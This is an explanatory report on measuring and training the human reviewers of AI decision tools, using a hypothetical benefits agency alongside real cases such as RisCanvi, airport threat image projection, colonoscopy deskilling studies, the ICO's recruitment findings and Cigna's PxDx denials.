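Suppose every file gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the flag is wrong. Wrong flags come with more evidence on average than correct ones, but the amounts overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a d′ of 1.4 means they are 1.4 standard deviations apart. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong flags from correct ones.

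A reviewer also has to decide how much evidence is enough to override a flag, a threshold psychologists call the criterion. Suppose reviewer C can tell wrong flags from correct ones as well as A can, but overrides on weaker evidence. C catches 71% of the wrong flags and cancels 20% of the correct ones, which again gives a d′ of 1.4. C's override rate is 35%, more than twice A's, even though the two are equally good at spotting errors.

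The two problems need different training. A reviewer with a low d′ has to learn where the model fails, while a reviewer like A may only need to be told how much worse a wrongful stop is than an overpayment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI tools usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so miss whether a tool's design has shifted people's criterion. It also found that subject expertise did not make people immune to such shifts.

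d′ has drawbacks as a score. It assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of flag. It also becomes infinite if a reviewer cancels no correct flags, which often happens in a short test. Analysts commonly get round this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total. Since d′ ignores the harm that each mistake does, the agency should always report it beside the two rates.

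### Override rates from Poland and Catalonia

Override rates from real systems are hard to interpret for the same reason. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1% of results.

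That override rate can at most set a ceiling on the catch rate. If clerks changed 1% of the profiles and 10% of all profiles were wrong, they caught no more than a tenth of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught every one. The override rate alone doesn't show how many profiles were wrong.

It also can't show why clerks overrode so little. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk who saw that a profile was wrong might therefore have left it alone, and training in spotting errors would not have changed that.

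In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. About 750 people use it daily, and their own evaluations seem to match the tool's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's level of success is between 75% and 80%. If that meant 20% of its ratings were wrong, and staff disagreed with 5% of all ratings, they would have corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

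A risk rating isn't right or wrong in the way that an overpayment flag is. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release, in which 42.7% of those rated medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. If a medium rating means a 30% chance of reoffending, most people correctly given that rating will not reoffend. When a high rating keeps inmates in prison, nobody finds out what they would have done outside.

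Audits can find errors for staff to look out for. Euronews (2024) reports that the Spanish firm Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" in the risk tool RisCanvi, but that the tool did not detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. To test whether staff notice this error, someone would have to give them such cases whose outcomes are already known. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) used a similar method. Participants predicted whether released prisoners would be back in prison within two years, and the researchers measured their accuracy with and without a risk tool.

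A high override rate is no easier to interpret. The Riyadh physicians overrode nearly all of their drug alerts, some with good reason and some without.

### What airports do

Airports have tested reviewers during live work for more than twenty years. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, which hardly any bags contain. A screener who can't recognize a bomb could work a whole career without anyone finding out, because a bomb might never come through. Airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message that the threat was fictional, or that she missed one, and records the result.

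The fictional threats also make threats less rare, which helps because people miss rare targets more often. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published experiments in which volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Newly trained airport screeners showed a similar effect in a later experiment. Further work suggested that the main reason is that people who rarely see a target need more evidence before they report one.

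The benefits agency's reviewers may therefore do better in a test where half of the flags are wrong than at work, where three in ten are. If the provider's repairs cut the share of wrong flags to just under 10%, reviewers may start to miss a larger share of those that remain, so the agency should keep testing after the model improves. However, these experiments involved glancing at pictures, and the effect may be weaker for a caseworker who works out a payment from documents.

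The airport method measures how well screeners find the threats in the software's library, so a high score is weak evidence that they would find a new kind of bomb. Any organisation that copied the method would share this weakness. Projected images can also look slightly artificial, and screeners may then learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats.

### Running seeded cases

A seeded case, the office equivalent of a projected threat, is a case with a known right answer that the organisation places in a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether she catches the AI's error.

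The best source of test claims is past claims that somebody has already investigated. The benefits agency has 60 wrong flags from the analyst's sample of 200, and she can turn these into test claims by changing the names, addresses and dates. The agency's data protection officer should check that nobody can recognise the claimants. The mix of wrong flags should match the real one, so out of 50, about 25 would be double counts, 15 would involve a letter or pending correction, and 10 would fit no known pattern.

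Seeded cases also need to look real. They should arrive in the usual queue, with the same badly scanned letters and irrelevant documents as real claims. A claim number in an unusual format, or a correspondence folder with nothing older than last week, would reveal that a case is seeded. Before using a batch, the analyst can mix it with real claims and ask two experienced caseworkers to identify the seeded ones. If they do clearly better than guessing, the cases need revising. Some seeded flags should be correct, or reviewers will learn to override whenever a file looks suspicious.

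Two people who know the benefit rules should separately work out the right payment for each test claim, without seeing the flag. If they disagree and can't settle it from the documents, the analyst should drop the claim from the test.

This step is much harder in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and ask whether the deployer's overseers would have to accept that interpretation of fairness. An employer can't mark a recruiter wrong for departing from a contested standard. It can test recruiters on cases with a plain error, such as a system that rejects an applicant for lacking a licence that is listed on her CV, but a recruiter's score would then measure only how well they catch plain errors.

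Suppose the agency has five reviewers who each handle 200 flags a month. If it adds eight seeded cases to each reviewer's queue, five of them with wrong flags, the share of flags that are wrong rises only from 30% to 31%. At 20 minutes a case, the test takes the team about 13 hours a month. The agency must reduce the reviewers' other work by that much, because otherwise the test would rush them.

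Reviewers should know that the agency seeds test cases, why it does so and what happens to the results, but not which cases are seeded. Secret testing would be hard to defend if it were discovered, and staff who felt tricked might stop reporting faults. The agency should consult staff representatives before testing starts. Only the analyst and whoever builds the cases need the list of seeded cases.

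Feedback should come soon enough for the reviewer to remember the file. Airport software gives it within seconds, but the benefits agency can't do that if all five reviewers get the same case, because the first would tell the others. The agency could wait until all five have decided, say within a week, and then show each reviewer the right payment, the document that proves it and any step they missed.

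Most importantly, a test must not harm a claimant. The agency should never put an error into a live claim to see whether someone notices. The payment system has to recognise test claims and block any letter, payment or debt they would produce, and the agency should check this block before the first test. If a reviewer phones an employer, the number on the file should reach the analyst, who can answer as the employer would. Test claims also have to stay out of the agency's statistics and the model's training data.

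The ICO's audit advice mentions a related method, mystery shopping, in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The wording is brief, but it seems to describe a test of whether a reviewer keeps to a sound decision when given a reason to drop it. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who cancels a seeded flag could get a message insisting that the two wage entries are separate. If she goes back to the records and sees that the entries are duplicates, her disagreement was meaningful. The ICO lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider.

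### How many cases are enough

A reviewer who catches 4 of 10 wrong flags and one who catches 20 of 50 both score 40%, but the second score is a much more precise estimate of the reviewer's ability. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated with the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula.

| Wrong flags caught | Score | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
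|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

After ten cases, the agency can't tell a reviewer who misses most errors from one who catches two-thirds of them. A ranking of its five reviewers based on such a test would mostly reflect luck. At five wrong flags a month, each reviewer takes ten months to reach 50. The team reaches 50 in two months, so the agency will find out whether its training works long before it can judge any one reviewer.

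A new reviewer can't wait ten months for a result. Before she starts, she could spend about a week on 100 test claims, 50 with wrong flags and 50 with correct ones. Her score may overstate her ability because half the flags are wrong, so it should be checked afterwards against the monthly seeded cases.

The wrongful override rate has to be estimated from separate cases, because three correct seeded flags a month are far too few. The analyst can use the random sample of overridden flags already being investigated. If 20% of reviewer A's sampled overrides turn out to be mistakes, and A overrode 155 flags in total, then A cancelled about 31 correct ones. The analyst can divide 31 by the estimated number of correct flags A reviewed to get A's wrongful override rate.

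### Choosing a pass mark

The law sets no pass mark, so the agency has to choose one, and it can start from its cost ratio. At five to one, a wrongful stop counts as five times as bad as a missed overpayment.

| What happens to the 1,000 flags | Wrong flags accepted | Correct flags overridden | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency accepts them all | 300 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Reviewer B | 253 | 108 | 1,373 |
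| Reviewer A | 180 | 35 | 935 |
| The agency ignores them all | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Reviewer C | 87 | 140 | 575 |
| A reviewer with an 80% catch rate and a 10% wrongful override rate | 60 | 70 | 370 |

A is much better than chance, but at this ratio the agency would do less harm by switching the model off than by having her review its flags. C is no better than A at telling correct flags from wrong ones, yet is worth having. A reviewer who cancels 5% of the correct flags, as A does, needs a catch rate above about 56% for her and the model together to do better than no model. At a ratio of one to one, the harm with A reviewing would be only 215 units, and she would easily pass. The official who chooses the ratio therefore largely decides which reviewers count as competent.

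The pass mark on the test should allow for luck. If the agency wants reviewers who catch 80% of wrong flags and requires 40 out of 50, about four in ten reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% would fail. With a pass mark of 35, about 3% of them would fail, and about 3% of reviewers with a true catch rate of 56% would pass. On a ten-case test with a pass mark of seven, 12% of the 80% group would fail and 29% of the 56% group would pass.

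A reviewer could also reach 35 by catching all 25 double counts and ten of the 15 missing letters, without finding any of the ten errors that fit no pattern. The analyst should therefore look at each type separately, even though ten cases give only a rough idea of how well a reviewer catches that type. The agency should set a limit for wrongful overrides too, because otherwise anyone could pass by cancelling everything.

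### What follows a failure

When a reviewer fails a test, the agency should first protect claimants. Until she passes, a colleague should check each flag she wants to accept. The agency should also reopen a sample of the flags she accepted recently, starting with those that could lead to someone losing their home. If A had reviewed a full month's flags, 180 of the 845 she accepted would be wrong, so these checks would soon find some of the errors.

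The agency then has to find out why she failed. Gaube and colleagues point out that a lack of attention, motivation or training can stop an overseer from noticing the relevant cues. If she missed nearly all the letters but caught the double counts, she probably needs an hour's teaching on letters. If her misses came late in the day and followed no pattern, more teaching is unlikely to help. If she found the duplicate entry but still accepted the flag, she may misjudge how much evidence she needs to override it, or may be afraid to do so. If four of the five reviewers fail the same case, the fault is probably in the system brief, the training or the case itself.

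A reviewer who fails the test should retake it with new cases, since the old ones would test her memory. A reviewer who keeps failing despite good training and enough time should move to other work. But the agency should not treat a first failure as misconduct. Reviewers who fear punishment may override the AI in any case that looks like a test, and the Polish clerks show how fear of supervisors can affect decisions.

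### When to test again

A pass applies to one reviewer, one version of the model and one use of it. The US memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to ensure that the people who operate high-impact AI are periodically trained and assessed, and lets each agency decide how often. It defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Significant changes to the intended purpose also count.

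The memorandum uses the term for reassessing a system's impact and reviewing waivers, and doesn't require a new test for operators after every such change. But the term is also a good basis for deciding when to retest reviewers. Their old scores are out of date if what they learned about the previous version would now mislead them. This could happen after a change in which claims the model gets wrong, but not after a change of colour scheme.

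Suppose a reviewer working with version 3.2 of the benefits model catches 135 of the 150 wrong flags caused by counting wages twice and 45 of the 150 other wrong flags, a catch rate of 60%. Version 3.3 no longer counts wages twice, but it misreads holiday pay on 100 claims, and she catches only ten of those errors. If she still catches 45 of the other 150, her catch rate falls to 22% (55 of 250). She works as well as before, but her rate falls because the new version no longer makes the errors she learned to find.

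The agency can detect a drop like this quickly. If she catches only 2 of 10 seeded holiday-pay errors, her true rate on them is probably between 6% and 51%. That range is too wide to rank her against colleagues, but all of it is below 56%, so ten cases are enough to show that reviewers need a lesson on holiday pay before they rely on their old habits. The analyst also has to retire the seeded double counts, because the model no longer makes that error.

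Reviewers need a new test when the use of the model changes, even if the software stays the same. If the agency began to use flags to open fraud investigations, a wrong flag would do far more harm and the old cost ratio would no longer apply. If it extended the model to self-employed claimants, reviewers would face files of a kind they have never practised on.

The agency has to decide for itself how long a reviewer can be away before she needs retesting. Three months would be reasonable, because the analyst checks a new sample of flags every three months. A reviewer who has been away longer will have missed at least one set of results, and possibly a new version of the system. She could do 20 test claims in her first week back, with a colleague checking her acceptances until her test results are ready.

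### Loss of skill

Reviewers' skills may also decline even if the system stays the same. If the model usually flags the suspicious entry, a caseworker may gradually lose the habit of looking for it herself and would then be worse at noticing when the model is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods.

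Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the tool, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result held after adjustment for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

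The study has serious limits, many of which they list themselves:

- It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.
- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may find less.
- The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.
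- The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In his review, Sánchez found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling, and he treats the result as an early signal.

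A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), didn't find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
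|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more with the tool, which was the only clear change. They didn't keep a clear advantage without it, and neither group did significantly worse after using it than before. However, some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest change could have gone undetected. They also gained general experience over the roughly two years they took part, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

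Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. That would be little help to a benefits agency, whose reviewers use the model every day. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period.

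The Polish figures also show how organisations can overestimate the benefit of AI. Before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the months afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures makes the tool seem helpful, though both were below the earlier rate. A benefits agency that compared reviewers with and without flags in the same month could also overestimate its model's benefit, if using the model had made them worse at unaided work.

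Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define these changes precisely. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. They distinguish four effects. The right-hand column of the table adds invented results for the benefits agency after a year.

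| Effect | What it compares | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the tool with never having it | 88% against 80%: 8 points better |
| Habituation | Continuous use with first use | 83% against 88%: 5 points worse |
| Global | Continuous use with never having it | 83% against 80%: 3 points better |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after continuous use with never having it | 76% against 80%: 4 points worse |

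The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial on the first day would have shown the agency a gain of eight points, but reviewers who use the model all year gain only three. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular supplementary training if a tool helps at first and the benefit then shrinks, whether because people rely on it too much or have begun to ignore it. They recommend realistic practice before anyone uses a tool on actual decisions if it does harm at first but people learn to use it well.

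To measure all four effects, the paper proposes randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, get it at different times, or lose it at different times. This design needs more people than an ordinary trial. The paper supports it with mathematics and simulations but reports no new workplace results.

The benefits agency could run a simpler test, in which each of its five reviewers decides ten settled claims a month with no flag on the screen. This would take the team about 17 hours a month and produce 300 decisions in six months. If reviewers normally get 80% of them right, the agency would probably detect a fall of ten percentage points from one half-year to the next, but it would miss a fall of six points, like the Polish one, more often than not. To find out whether the model caused a fall, the agency would also need to test reviewers who don't use it. It could do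 this by introducing the model in one office at a time and starting the tests in every office before the first one switches it on.

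## What training cannot fix

A reviewer can pass every test her employer sets and still accept an AI tool's output at work with little checking. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, includes the case of a manager trained to review every applicant's score. The tool rates each applicant red, amber or green, and she can open the answers behind each rating. She concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

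The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The test in UK law is whether a human meaningfully took part in each decision, and a manager who applies the tool's result without considering whether it is right has not done so. Her training doesn't change that. She knew what to do and had the applicants' answers in front of her, but she didn't use that knowledge or those answers when she rejected the reds.

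The case study matches what the ICO found among real employers. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates themselves. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers. A rejection might therefore be an automated decision even when a person chose the successful applicant in the same competition.

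The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These self-reports don't show which outputs were checked, so a manager who reads every output marked green and none marked red could truthfully report the same.

### What a competent reviewer still needs

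Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues build on, argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to see when she should, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance), and wants to do the job properly. Training mainly supplies the knowledge. The employer largely determines the other three conditions by how it organises the work.

The benefits agency can check whether its reviewers have what they need to disagree with the AI. They need the wage records, the correspondence folder, and permission to phone an employer. A reviewer who sees only a score of 74 and a one-line reason has no basis for judging whether the flag is right. Reviewers also need the authority to cancel a flag without a supervisor's approval.

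A reviewer who cancels a flag may be blamed personally if the claimant turns out to have been overpaid, but if she accepts a wrong flag, she can say that she followed the system, so a nervous reviewer will accept. The agency can reduce this pressure by judging each decision on the evidence in the file at the time, and by treating a careless acceptance as seriously as a careless cancellation.

Performance targets can undo the effects of training. Suppose the agency's dashboard shows the total it demands back each month, and the average demand is €400. Reviewers who stop 240 wrong demands reduce that total by €96,000, so doing their job well makes the team look worse. A target for flags closed per hour has a similar effect, because accepting a flag unread takes seconds and checking it takes 20 minutes. The agency could count verified correct decisions instead, though those figures would arrive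 later.

Keeping reviewers motivated is harder. Faas and colleagues warn that overseeing AI for long periods can become monotonous, stressful or detached from the expertise people trained for. Giving reviewers ordinary casework alongside the flags might help, and would keep them in practice at working out payments themselves.

### 125 hours for 1,000 flags

Checking a flag properly takes 20 minutes and recording the result takes another two, so 1,000 flags a month take about 367 hours. Suppose the agency's five reviewers have other duties and can each give flags only 25 hours a month. Their combined 125 hours allow seven and a half minutes for each flag, or enough time to check and record 341 of them properly.

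The table assumes perfect reviewers, who get every file they open right. Costs use the agency's five-to-one ratio for wrongful stops.

| How the reviewers work | Wrong flags accepted | Overpayments let through | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open files in queue order and accept the rest | 198 | 0 | 990 |
| Open files in queue order and drop the rest | 0 | 461 | 461 |
| Open the two known error patterns first and accept the rest | 58 | 0 | 290 |
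| Open every file (367 hours) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, perfect reviewers catch only 34% of the wrong flags because they don't have time to open the other files, so no training could raise that figure. Switching the model off would cause 700 units of harm, which is less than the agency would cause by running it with this staffing and accepting the flags nobody had time to review.

The option in the third row is the cheapest way to use 125 hours, and it depends on what reviewers learned in training about double counting and missing letters. But it stops payments to 659 people whose files nobody opened, including 58 who were owed the money. These claimants are in the same position as the red applicants. An agency that wants a person to review every decision has to pay for the other 242 hours or flag fewer claims.

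### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna has a claims process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors, who can deny it as medically unnecessary.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims in bulk without opening patients' files. According to Becker's summary of the report, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

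Medical training can't help a doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each denial, because that isn't long enough to read a diagnosis. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said it speeds up payments for common, relatively low-cost procedures. By Cigna's figures, the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles, and its denials are less than 1% of the company's total claims. Patients have already been treated when their claims go through the process, and the company says providers in its network shouldn't bill them if a claim is denied. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* also reports Cigna's explanation that a doctor reviews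 each unmatched claim individually, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

Whether PxDx is AI matters little here, because the doctor's position would be the same if a neural network had produced the list. The high share of automatic payments is a fair point about the process as a whole, but it doesn't show whether anyone read a claim that was denied. The two accounts also agree on batches of up to 50, but they differ on what the doctor does with a batch. So far, the public evidence on that is mainly ProPublica's reporting.

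Patients sued in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two are left.

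No court has ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask the judge to let them sue on behalf of other patients, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose that request. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

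### Oversight as cover

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a badly supported reviewer can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He objects that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often follow it when they shouldn't. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems by assuming that people can oversee them. For example, if three in ten of a model's flags are wrong, an agency that might otherwise have had to defend the model can answer that a caseworker checks every flag.

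Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both. The benefits agency, for example, would have to publish its reviewers' catch rate before it sent the first demand.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. Much of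 the public account focused on the pilots' errors.

A caseworker who has seven and a half minutes to review each flag is at high risk of being blamed for mistakes that her workload contributed to. When a household loses its home over a wrong demand, the log contains her name, the time and the word "accepted", but not who set her workload. An agency that records the reviewer's decision should therefore also record how many flags she had that day and who approved that number.

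Green's first objection is too strong if taken as a claim about all reviewers. The Allegheny County hotline workers often noticed when a risk score was too low, and practice with missed faults made engineering students much less likely to overlook the next one. But these people had independent information or had already seen the system fail. Green's argument is hard to answer where an employer provides neither, as in the batches of denials that ProPublica described.

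### Reasons to keep a reviewer

The best practical reason for reviewing cases is that reviewers may have information the model lacks, such as the letters that clear some of the benefits agency's claimants. That advantage lasts only until the provider gives the model the letters, after which reviewers need another.

Accountability is a different kind of reason to keep a person in the decision, because it would remain even if the model were more accurate than any caseworker. Somebody has to be able to explain to the cleaner why the agency stopped her money, and to restore it if the explanation is inadequate. Under Elish's argument, the person who answers for the decision must have been able to change it, and the official who chose the threshold and the workload must answer for those choices.

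The affected person also has a claim to be heard. A claimant may want to say that she reported the change by phone, or that her employer has gone bankrupt and can't confirm anything. A model that takes only payroll data can't take either into account. An appeal can give her a hearing, but it may come after she has missed the rent, which is a good reason to hear her before the payment stops. A phone call from someone with authority to cancel the demand would serve her better than a caseworker who silently clicks through flags.

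### When the pair does worse than one of them

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the common assumption that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports the results in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations.

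| The pair compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last two rows show much of the reason. People who were better than the AI improved with its help, but when people were worse than the AI, the pair did worse than the AI alone.

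Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference on average, so adding them to the reviewer's screen may not fix weak reviewing.

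The experiments varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. The researchers also chose what to score, usually accuracy, and gave no credit for hearing a claimant.

To apply the result, the benefits agency has to compare its caseworkers with the model on the flagged claims they see, not on all claims. The model is right about only 70% of flagged claims, and a caseworker who works out the payment from wage records and letters should do better. If she has time to open the file, her job is closer to identifying birds than to spotting fake reviews.

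### Trials with language models

Medical trials from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians managed patients' care better with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to improve on such results by redesigning how physicians and the AI work together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its reasoning with the physician's, and point out where they disagreed. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other committed to an answer before seeing it.

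| | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it, but neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The paper's abstract gives the AI's own score as 90% instead of 87%. The physicians therefore avoided the large drops in accuracy that less accurate humans caused in many earlier experiments, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI's score. The cases were written summaries that already contained the relevant facts. In a clinic, the physician has to gather those facts by taking the history and examining the patient, and she may contribute most there.

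The AI's analysis also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and it was too small to detect modest differences between answering first and seeing the AI's analysis first.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports favourable results in 121 of 140 studies. These results offer limited reassurance because the studies typically compared clinicians with and without AI, and only some also tested the AI alone. Few measured patient outcomes. The paper also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams of clinicians and AI seldom outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

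### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

The trials by Goh and Everett used GPT-4, and newer models are stronger, so more reviewers are likely to oversee a system that is more accurate than they are on average. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working alone would be right in 850. If she overrides the system whenever her answer differs, every final decision matches the answer she would have given alone, and accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

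Now suppose she overrides only when she holds a document the system never received. In 40 overrides, she corrects 25 errors and introduces 15, which raises accuracy to 96%. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can therefore improve it, as long as more than half of her overrides are right. At the benefits agency's five-to-one ratio, it is enough for more than one in six to be right.

Her job is then to check what she is better placed to know, instead of making the whole decision again. She can check whether the wages in the file belong to the right person, whether that person is self-employed and so outside what the system was tested on, and whether they have said something that isn't in the data. Instructions could limit overrides to reasons like these and send other disagreements to a senior caseworker. The analyst would compare the senior caseworker's decisions with verified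 outcomes. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that AI should do only the parts of a decision that it clearly does better. However, only three of their experiments had divided the work in advance, and the average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

If verified outcomes show that even these overrides do more harm than good, the agency should stop asking for them. It would still need someone to hear claimants and someone to halt the system when a wage file is corrupted, but neither has to approve every case.

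### Where case review cannot work

One option is to redesign the task so that fewer decisions need a reviewer. The code matching in PxDx is fairly harmless when it pays a claim, and the dispute is about denials. The benefits agency could likewise let software close claims in the claimant's favour and have its reviewers spend their time on decisions to stop payments. This works less well in hiring, where giving a place to one applicant denies it to another.

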